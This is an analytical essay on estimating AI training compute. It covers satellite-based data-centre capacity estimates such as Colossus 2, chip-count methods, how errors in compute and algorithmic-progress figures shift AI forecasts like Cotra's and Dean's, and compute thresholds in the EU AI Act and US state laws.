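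Summit and several other systems from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend. Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether these were the largest of their time or whether the dataset is missing others. They also note that the early systems served mainly scientific research. The 2.5 figure therefore reasonably describes how AI clusters grew once companies began building them for large training runs, but not the growth of the record since 2019.

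### From cooling fans to chips

Satellite images can reveal a data centre that its owner hasn't described. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories: rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Images taken over several months show when each part of the site was ready.

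Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power needed per installed chip gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by one chip's peak speed gives the site's performance. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

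A Google data centre in Omaha shows how well the first step can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 212 megawatts by the usual industry conversion.

In other cases where Epoch AI had a figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But according to a footnote, the largest error used to be higher and the researchers tuned the model partly on the same comparison data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Based on the specifications alone, an estimate could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two. Taking this into account, Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

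Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an implausible figure for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, which makes the work harder to reproduce. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies and keeps it private.

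Air-quality permits provide a partial check on estimates of a data centre's power capacity. A data centre with diesel generators normally needs one, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have backup capacity far below their peak demand. Epoch AI compared six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including its own models and direct reports of capacity. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

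### How large a run Colossus 2 could hold

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The data centre's IT power was about 946 megawatts in the summer of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still gave that figure in November.

The site is unusual because SpaceX, the parent company, described its chips in the filing for its stock-market listing. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers. This comes to 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other IT equipment, which brings it to 2.18 kilowatts. The number of chips at the whole site would then be

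946,000 kW / 2.18 kW ≈ 434,000.

The filing lists 440,000 chips: the first cluster, a second of 110,000, and an expansion of at least 220,000. The two numbers agree closely because they share a source. The filing's power figures for the three phases add up to 830 megawatts, and 830 × 1.14 is 946. The satellite images added evidence that the expansion, which was still a plan in the filing, could be running by June 2026. By then the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power. Using that figure would give 390,000 chips, about 11 per cent fewer than in the filing.

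The term "GB200" could also have caused a twofold error, because it strictly means a unit with two chips. Epoch AI finds that people who quote such numbers usually mean single chips, and 1.9 kilowatts is about right for one chip and its share of a server.

Epoch AI puts the combined peak speed of the 440,000 chips at 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the middle of the range that is typical of large runs,

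C = 2.2 × 10²¹ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Utilisation over 90 days | With 8-bit numbers | With 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 40% | 6.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 60% | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 5.1 × 10²⁷ |

Developers who switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may not get the full doubling. The arithmetic takes half as long, but chips still spend some time waiting for data, so utilisation tends to fall. The lower figure for 40 per cent utilisation, 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is therefore more cautious, and it is still about seven times the estimate for Grok 4. At that rate the site would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question, in less than four weeks.

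These are ceilings on a single run, because they assume that one model has every chip for the whole 90 days. Colossus 2 is shared by three companies, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming tools. If a developer had a third of the site, its ceiling would be a third as high. But a developer can also train one model across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, so a company that owns a site can exceed that site's ceiling. The calculation also can't be used to detect an undeclared training run.

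Satellite estimates also help check owners' claims. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that an image from Epoch AI showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's page on Colossus 2 now gives its IT power for that month as 239 megawatts, about a quarter of what Musk claimed.

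Later company figures are closer to Epoch AI's estimates. SpaceX's quarterly report in the summer of 2026 gave its total capacity as 1.4 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 340 megawatts for the company's older Memphis site, which brings Epoch AI's total for the two sites to 1,286 megawatts. If SpaceX meant IT power, that total is 8 per cent below the company's. If SpaceX included cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's estimates would be too high, because its usual allowance for these would raise its total to 1.8 gigawatts.

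### Why the totals differ

| | Chip sales | Census of clusters | Data-centre sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Chips delivered | Clusters with public descriptions | Capacity installed at known sites |
| Estimated share of the world's AI compute | Over 90% | 10–20% (March 2025) | 45% (November 2026) |
| Growth per year | 2.5× in quarterly sales | 2.5× in leading clusters | 3.3× in the largest site |

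Only the sales method produces something close to a world total. With the other two, researchers add up the systems they have found and estimate what is missing by comparing the sum with chip production or sales. They therefore can't use one method to confirm another's total. If the sales estimate were a quarter too high, the share that Epoch AI has found at known sites would be about 56 per cent instead of 45. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for that share is 30 to 78 per cent.

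Epoch AI's estimate of the number of Amazon Trainium2 chips can be checked against Amazon's own figure. Epoch AI estimated 2.5 million in January 2026, and a month later Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million, so the estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI started from two large campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, where its documentation now lists about a million chips at the end of 2025. It then scaled up by assuming that the two campuses held 70 to 85 per cent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 per cent of all Trainium2 chips.

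The middle of both ranges would put 58 per cent of all Trainium2 chips at the two sites. If Amazon's total and the site estimates are both right, the true share was nearly three-quarters. The site count may therefore have been accurate, and the mistake may have come from guessing how many chips were elsewhere. The current calculation gives 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million that does contain Amazon's figure. This suggests treating a sum over known sites as a minimum for world totals and being wary of any factor used to scale it up.

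The growth rates differ because they measure different things. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The census found the same rate, but this is partly a coincidence, since it measures the largest clusters over a longer period. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for electrical power every ten months, which are annual factors of 3.3 and 2.3. Their ratio implies that computing power per watt grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues found for leading clusters.

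Which data centre is the largest depends on whether size is measured by power or computing capacity. In November 2026 the Indiana campus had the most power, about 1,037 megawatts, but Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first in computing capacity because its chips do more calculations per watt.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) states that its figures show ownership, not usage, and the two can be very different. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic has rented all of it since May 2026. A count by owner would assign Colossus 1's 276,000 H100-equivalents to SpaceXAI, even though its rival Anthropic uses them.

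To estimate usage, researchers need information from the companies. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into chips using Nvidia's specifications and assumptions about which models OpenAI was renting. It checked the result by dividing the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible rental prices, which gave a broadly similar figure. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because it includes an internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor that may have had an interest in making Anthropic look small. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

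Google and Meta own their chips but use them for much besides frontier models. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's own models for companies. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier laboratory and SpaceXAI total 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Their share of the world's operating capacity depends on how long chips take to install, which nobody has measured well. It is 38 per cent if installation takes three months and 51 per cent if it takes six.

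Finding out how much of the capacity went to training is even harder. Satellite images show the equipment needed to run the chips at full load, regardless of what the chips are doing. The type of chip is at best a hint. Google designed its v5e and v6e chips mainly for inference and its v5p and v7 mainly for training, but Nvidia's customers use the same models for both. The estimate that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research came from reported figures for the company, and could not have come from counting hardware.

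### Records that governments keep

Much of the evidence in these estimates comes from official records, most of which governments created for other purposes. Local authorities issue permits to control air pollution. Securities regulators require the financial reports behind the sales estimates, and SpaceX described Colossus 2 in a securities filing. Laws that require owners to report clusters directly could make some of this inference unnecessary.

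Customs records come closer to a national count. Epoch AI combined them with data on domestic production and estimated that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. In the census of clusters, the American share was about 75 per cent and the Chinese share 15 per cent. The two estimates cover different periods, and the census may understate the American share because it omits so many of Google's chips. Customs records also miss some chips, including smuggled ones.

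Official estimates aren't necessarily better than private ones. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's production of AI chips in 2025 at 200,000, while SemiAnalysis and Bernstein expected 700,000 or more. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, leaving out those Huawei made with essential parts from TSMC in Taiwan or with imported memory. If so, both figures could be right, but using the official one as Huawei's total output would understate it by a factor of at least 3.5.

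## How compute figures enter forecasts, and what errors do to them

Forecasters who use compute to predict a date need four numbers: the training compute of the largest current models (C), the factor by which it grows each year (g), the factor by which better algorithms add to it each year (a), and the compute that a future system would need with today's algorithms (R). If both growth factors stay constant, the wait in years is

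T = ln(R / C) / (ln g + ln a).

The product of g and a is the yearly growth in effective compute, which a report from the foundation Open Philanthropy defines as software multiplied by physical compute. The report suggests that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, a gain of about 1.6 times a year. At 3 times a year, which is closer to recent estimates, one 2025 FLOP would be worth 243 from 2020.

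### Two forecasts, and one that leaves compute out

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone would be able and willing to pay to train a transformative AI (TAI), one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, she multiplied three quantities for each future year: the money someone would spend on a single training run, the FLOP a dollar would buy, and the gain from better algorithms since 2020. The most expensive run in a published paper had cost about $1 million. Cotra expected spending to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double about every two years. She expected the FLOP per dollar to double every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. She expected all three trends to level off eventually.

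Most of the report estimates the compute requirement. Cotra put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and guessed that a model with similar abilities would need ten times as much. From the model's likely size and the amount of data it would need, she estimated the requirement at roughly 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by the "effective horizon", the number of seconds the model has to act before it learns how well it did. The horizon could be anywhere from one second to 32 years, which alone spreads the estimate over nine orders of magnitude. She weighted this and several other ways of estimating the requirement, and got a median date of 2052.

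Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, started from the supply of chips. Dean put the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and expected it to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and factories producing 1.65 times as much. The leading company's share of the stock would also grow, by about 1.5 times a year, so its compute would grow 3.4 times a year. One of Dean's training runs lasts from July 2025 to February 2026. The world has 18 million H100-equivalents, the company uses 9 per cent of them, and it devotes 40 per cent of its share to training. At 30 per cent utilisation over seven and a half months, or 2.0 × 10⁷ seconds,

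C = 18 × 10⁶ × 0.09 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.0 × 10⁷ × 0.3 ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

(Elsewhere Dean assumes 40 per cent utilisation, which would raise the answer by a third, or nearly three months of growth.)

An accurate forecast of the world's chip stock does not guarantee an accurate forecast of the largest training run. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million. But the largest training run on public record in mid-2026 was an eighth of Dean's figure. Someone may have done a larger one in secret. Even so, Dean's 40 per cent for training also looks high compared with Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, although Dean's category includes more than final runs.

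Dean doesn't convert a FLOP total into a date for any capability. The milestones in AI 2027 come with separate assumptions that AI systems will speed up AI research by a factor of 4 in early 2027 and 2,000 by the end of that year.

Other forecasters leave compute out of the calculation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one scale of capability. The best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper then converted the scale into time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30). According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*,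 the AI Futures team guessed that AI systems would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving themselves.

This kind of forecast still has a level, a growth rate and a requirement, but in units of task length. Errors in FLOP estimates can't affect it directly, but they can affect judgements about whether the trend will last. Ho and colleagues warn that slower growth in compute could slow the growth in capability.

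### A wrong level and a wrong growth rate

Suppose a forecaster's value for C is too low by a factor of k. The predicted date will be too late by

ln k / (ln g + ln a).

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms don't improve, a twofold error in compute shifts the forecast date by ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. If algorithms also improve, the same error shifts the date by less, because effective compute grows faster and closes the twofold gap sooner. The table applies this calculation to the errors from earlier sections.

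| Error in the level | Shift at 5× a year | Shift at 5× a year with algorithmic gains of 3× |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (typical gap between the two methods of calculation) | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2× | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3× (Epoch AI's "Confident" label) | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10× ("Likely") | 17 months | 10 months |
| 31× ("Speculative") | 26 months | 15 months |

In a footnote to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim suggests that existing estimates might be good enough for trends over several years if they are accurate to within one order of magnitude. Accepting that margin means the estimated level of compute could be off by up to about a year and a half of growth.

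The shift doesn't depend on how far away the target is. An error in the growth rate does more damage the longer the forecast runs. Here are the waits for two gaps in effective compute, with physical compute growing fivefold a year:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Wait for a 1,000-fold gap | Wait for a million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
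| 3× | 15× | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 6× | 30× | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 16× | 80× | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |

The algorithmic gains in the table differ by more than a factor of five, but for the 1,000-fold gap they change the forecast date by only a year. If a forecaster's central estimate is 15 times a year, the date for that gap will be accurate to within six months as long as the true rate is between about 10 and 29 times a year. For the same accuracy over a trillion-fold gap, roughly the distance in Cotra's report, the true rate would have to be between 13 and 17.

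Measurement error distorts the estimated growth rate when the error changes over time. Suppose the first estimate in a series is three times too low and the last is three times too high. Over 14 years, this inflates the annual growth factor by 17 per cent, while over 27 months it multiplies that factor by almost 2.7. Growth estimates from long series are therefore much more reliable than those from short ones, as Epoch AI found with its own data. From 2010 to May 2024, the training compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Since February 2022 alone, it grew 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. If compute were the only thing growing, a thousandfold increase would take 4.5 to 5.3 years at the rates in the first interval, and anywhere from under 3 years to 17 at those in the second.

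### The 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing by a factor of 11.5 a year. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) reported a doubling time of about six months, or a factor of four a year, and concluded that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure had been biased towards fast progress.

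Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. At OpenAI's rate, the largest training run would have reached about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the extrapolation would have been about 150 times too high. Between those two models, training compute actually grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year.

The revision came mostly from a larger sample. OpenAI had about 15 models and Epoch AI had more than 120, but both used the same two methods of calculation. Epoch AI also found a group of models from large companies, starting around 2015 and 2016, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the usual trend. This jump could explain most of the difference. At a six-month doubling time, compute grows about 1,400-fold over the roughly five years that OpenAI's trend covered. Multiplying that by a single jump of 100- to 1,000-fold gives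 total growth of 140,000- to 1.4 million-fold, a range that includes OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold. A sample of only 15 models is too small to distinguish a one-time increase in spending by a few rich companies from rapid steady growth.

Epoch AI's revision could also have misled forecasters. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to the large companies' models and found that their training compute doubled every ten months, or grew 2.3 times a year. These models were the most relevant to a forecast of the frontier, and the trend held when Epoch AI changed its definition of a large model. But a forecaster who extended it from GPT-3 would have predicted 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for July 2025, a twenty-fourth of the actual figure.

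Poor inputs may also have made the measured trend slightly too slow. When developers didn't publish the details, Epoch AI often assumed 10 per cent utilisation and guessed the chip from the year. If true utilisation had risen from 10 to 35 per cent over a decade while the assumption stayed the same, true growth of 4.5 times a year would have been measured as 4.0. That error is small compared with the effect of choosing which models to include.

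### Algorithmic progress is partly what is left over

Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress by working out how much models improved, subtracting the part they attribute to additional compute, and crediting the rest to algorithms. If they miss some of the compute, they credit its effect to algorithms as well.

Suppose physical compute grew fivefold in a year and algorithms improved threefold, so effective compute grew fifteenfold. If developers did not disclose a growing amount of compute used for post-training and synthetic data, outsiders might measure only fourfold growth in physical compute. They would then infer an algorithmic gain of 15 / 4 = 3.75. If a forecaster takes both numbers from the same study, they still multiply to 15 and the forecast date doesn't change. The error matters if the forecaster combines the 3.75 with a correct compute figure from another source, because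 5 × 3.75 gives almost 19 instead of 15. It also matters when estimating progress if compute stopped growing. Algorithms alone would close a 1,000-fold gap in effective compute in 6.3 years at the true rate, but in 5.2 years at the inferred one.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results from 2012 to 2023 for about 231 models on three standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law in which a model's loss depends on its number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D):

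L = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ.

They then made both terms shrink exponentially with the publication date, so that a newer model gets a lower loss from the same N and D. If improvements double the effective number of parameters every T_N months and the effective data every T_D months, then effective compute, which is proportional to N × D, doubles every

1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D) months.

The preferred version of the equation, one of about 90 compared, gave a doubling time for algorithmic efficiency of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means algorithms improved by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gave almost the same middle value but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, and the low end of that interval would mean improvement by a factor of 256 a year.

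Ho and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. This is about three times what the central rate would give over nine years, and the data don't directly show a gain that large. They also couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data, and they point out that researchers introduced new algorithms and more compute at the same time, which makes it hard to say which caused an improvement.

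The 2025 paper on benchmarks, which shares its lead author with the 2024 one, deals with this last problem by comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. For three generations of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute. The slope, k, shows how much capability comes from compute alone. They used it to remove the effect of compute from other leading models and measured how fast the remainder rose, which came to 0.297 units a year. With an average slope of 0.168, the yearly gain is

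e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in total. To produce that increase with compute alone, developers would have needed e^(0.55 / 0.168), or about 26, times as much compute each year. The algorithmic gain is the part that compute growth leaves unexplained, roughly 26 divided by the measured growth in compute. If compute grew 4.5 times a year, the gain is about 6. If it actually grew 6 times, the gain is 4.4, and if it grew only 3 times, the gain is 8.8.

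The slope matters even more. It was 0.18 and 0.20 for the first two generations of Llama, which gives gains of about 5 and 4 times a year, but 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which gives a gain of 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is different, and each slope comes from only four models. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year. Better compute figures wouldn't narrow that range much, because Meta published the size and training data of these models, but adding more families of models would.

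| Study | Models | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Six image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | Slopes from 12 Llama models | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same, most efficient models | Slopes from 12 Llama models | 9× | 3–40× |

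The rows measure different things, so the higher numbers at the bottom don't show that progress sped up. The last row follows the models with the best algorithms at each date, which aren't always the most capable ones. The 2025 estimates can also include gains from post-training, which the 2024 paper left out.

Ho and colleagues found that capability growth may have accelerated, from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards, but their method also detected accelerations in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none. If the acceleration was real, some of it must be due to the compute that developers used to train reasoning models, and few have disclosed how much they used. An analyst with only pre-training figures would attribute all of the acceleration to algorithms.

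*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. Its experiments suggest that the gain from new algorithms depends on how much compute a developer uses. At the performance level of a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested together gave a gain of only about 7.9 times over an LSTM, an older type of language model. At the scale of 2023's large models the gain was far greater, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data.

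If this is right, developers got part of the "algorithmic" gain by scaling up, and g and a are not independent. A forecaster who halves the assumed growth in compute but keeps the algorithmic gain unchanged would then predict too early a date. A forecaster who extends the historical gain also assumes that advances as useful as the transformer will continue to appear.

### Growth in 2026 and what could slow it

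No growth rate for training compute is both recent and reliable. The estimate of 4.1 times a year uses data only up to May 2024, and developers have disclosed less since then. In mid-2026, Grok 4 still held the public record for training compute. Growth from GPT-3 to that record is 4.3 times a year if measured to Grok 4's release, but 3.4 if measured to mid-2026. If compute were the only thing growing, a thousandfold increase would take 11 months longer at the lower rate.

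Spending is easier to follow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, as Dean assumes, the two companies' compute is growing about 5.6 and 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI also reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027. If capacity grew from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, power would grow 2.3 times a year, and compute about 3.2 times if compute per watt kept improving at the recent rate. That is close to Dean's 3.4, but it is based on a company's plan rather than a measurement.

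The total computing power of chips sold is growing about 2.5 times a year, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. If those runs grew 4.5 times a year and supply kept growing at its current rate, their share of the world's compute would rise tenfold in four years. Their share can keep rising for a while, because even the largest runs use a small part of the world's chips, but not indefinitely.

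Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, projects that growth in global AI compute will fall from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits. Dean also uses a growth rate of 1.25 after 2027, but for the quantity of chips produced. Multiplying that by Dean's efficiency gain of 1.35 would give growth in computing power of about 1.7 times a year, so the two forecasts differ more than the shared figure suggests.

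Money and power set further limits. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends for AI supercomputers to 2030 and projected a leading system with two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts, almost nine times that of the largest site in November 2026. Cotra capped spending at 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP for five years, based on a comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Earlier predictions of when spending growth would end have not been especially accurate. *Transformative AI and Compute* mentions a 2018 prediction that the spending trend would last another 3.5 to 10 years. Most of that time has passed, and spending is still multiplying every year.

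Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. Training runs have lengthened by about 30 per cent a year over the past decade, and recent large ones have taken up to 90 days. At that rate, they would last about nine months by the end of the decade. Few developers are likely to go much beyond a year, because a model that took longer to train would use old algorithms and chips and be released after its competitors. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 4.5 times a year to about 3.5 times, even if spending keeps growing and hardware keeps improving at the same rate.

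Slowdowns like these matter mainly for distant targets. Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year for two more years and then doubles each year, while algorithms improve threefold a year throughout. Closing a 1,000-fold gap then takes 2.8 years instead of 2.6, while closing a million-fold gap takes 6.7 years instead of 5.1.

### If nobody knows the requirement

Nobody knows how much compute a transformative model would need, and this uncertainty affects forecasts far more than a factor-of-two error in measured compute. Cotra's reference points ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation a human brain does in 32 years, to at least 10⁴¹ FLOP, the computation done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten gives from Epoch AI's data, each order of magnitude takes about a year. The two reference points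 are then about 17 years apart, while a factor-of-two error in current compute moves the forecast date by about three and a half months.

For the level, I think this objection is correct. More precise figures for current models would do almost nothing for a forecast like Cotra's.

An error in the assumed growth rate of compute can move a forecast date by years. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's inputs with a later assessment by John Crox. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, while the later assessment put the figure at 10.7. Closing a trillion-fold gap takes 21.6 years at the first rate and 11.7 years at the second. With growth at 3.6 times a year, the compute requirement would have to change by five and a half orders of magnitude to move the date as far.

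About three quarters of the shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. She had assumed a gain of 30 per cent a year, and the later figure was 200 per cent. Her main source was the 2020 study of six image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she thought progress towards a transformative model would be slower. She wrote that of the four main parts of her forecasting model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

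Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, and the successor's median date moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the compute requirement was about right, since 2030 matches what many people now expect. That is weak evidence, because those expectations could be wrong too, and the post acknowledges that the result may have been luck. The error in the growth rates is better established, because comparing Cotra's inputs with later measurements is enough to show it, regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

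The post also argues that the choice between horizons of seconds, hours and years makes little difference in a model that spans twelve orders of magnitude. I don't think that follows. Moving from the middle of Cotra's short range of horizons to the middle of her long one adds six orders of magnitude, or about six years at the faster growth rate and eleven at the slower one. The horizons had little effect on her median because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out.

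Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single values instead of distributions for the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress. As a result, the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median. Even when the compute requirement is very uncertain, a forecast should also include the uncertainty about growth, because the two add up.

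The objection is also weaker when forecasters define the requirement relative to existing models. Someone who expects a certain ability at 1,000 times GPT-4's compute can have the wrong figure for GPT-4 and still get the right date, provided the estimates for later models are off by the same factor. These errors don't cancel when the requirement is based on the brain.

Sometimes the compute requirement is known exactly. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks about a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027, so all the uncertainty comes from the current level of compute, its growth rate and disclosure. Assuming growth by a factor of 4.5 a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest training run would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of that year. If the estimate for Grok 4 was three times too high, the date moves to September 2026, still well before the deadline. A forecast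 that the threshold will be met in time is therefore fairly safe, but nobody can confirm it until someone publishes a figure.

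## Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models extra duties apply to, so an error in estimating compute that would move a forecast date by only a few months can determine whether a law applies.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York have since put the 10²⁶ threshold into statutes, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

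| Rule | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2025) | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| US executive order (2023–2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Notification, and reports on safety tests and on the security of the model's parameters |
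| The same order | Clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second | A report on the cluster |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports, and a published safety framework from the larger companies |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework and incident reports |

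### The two European numbers

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks, without setting a compute threshold. The European Commission added one in its guidelines to give developers a simple test. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. This criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can be.

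The threshold comes from a recital in the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should usually count. The Commission looked at the compute used to train eight models of about that size. Two of the eight would be classified differently by compute than by parameter count. One has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while the other has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission looks at what a model can do in such cases anyway, so an error in the compute estimate matters less here than at the higher threshold.

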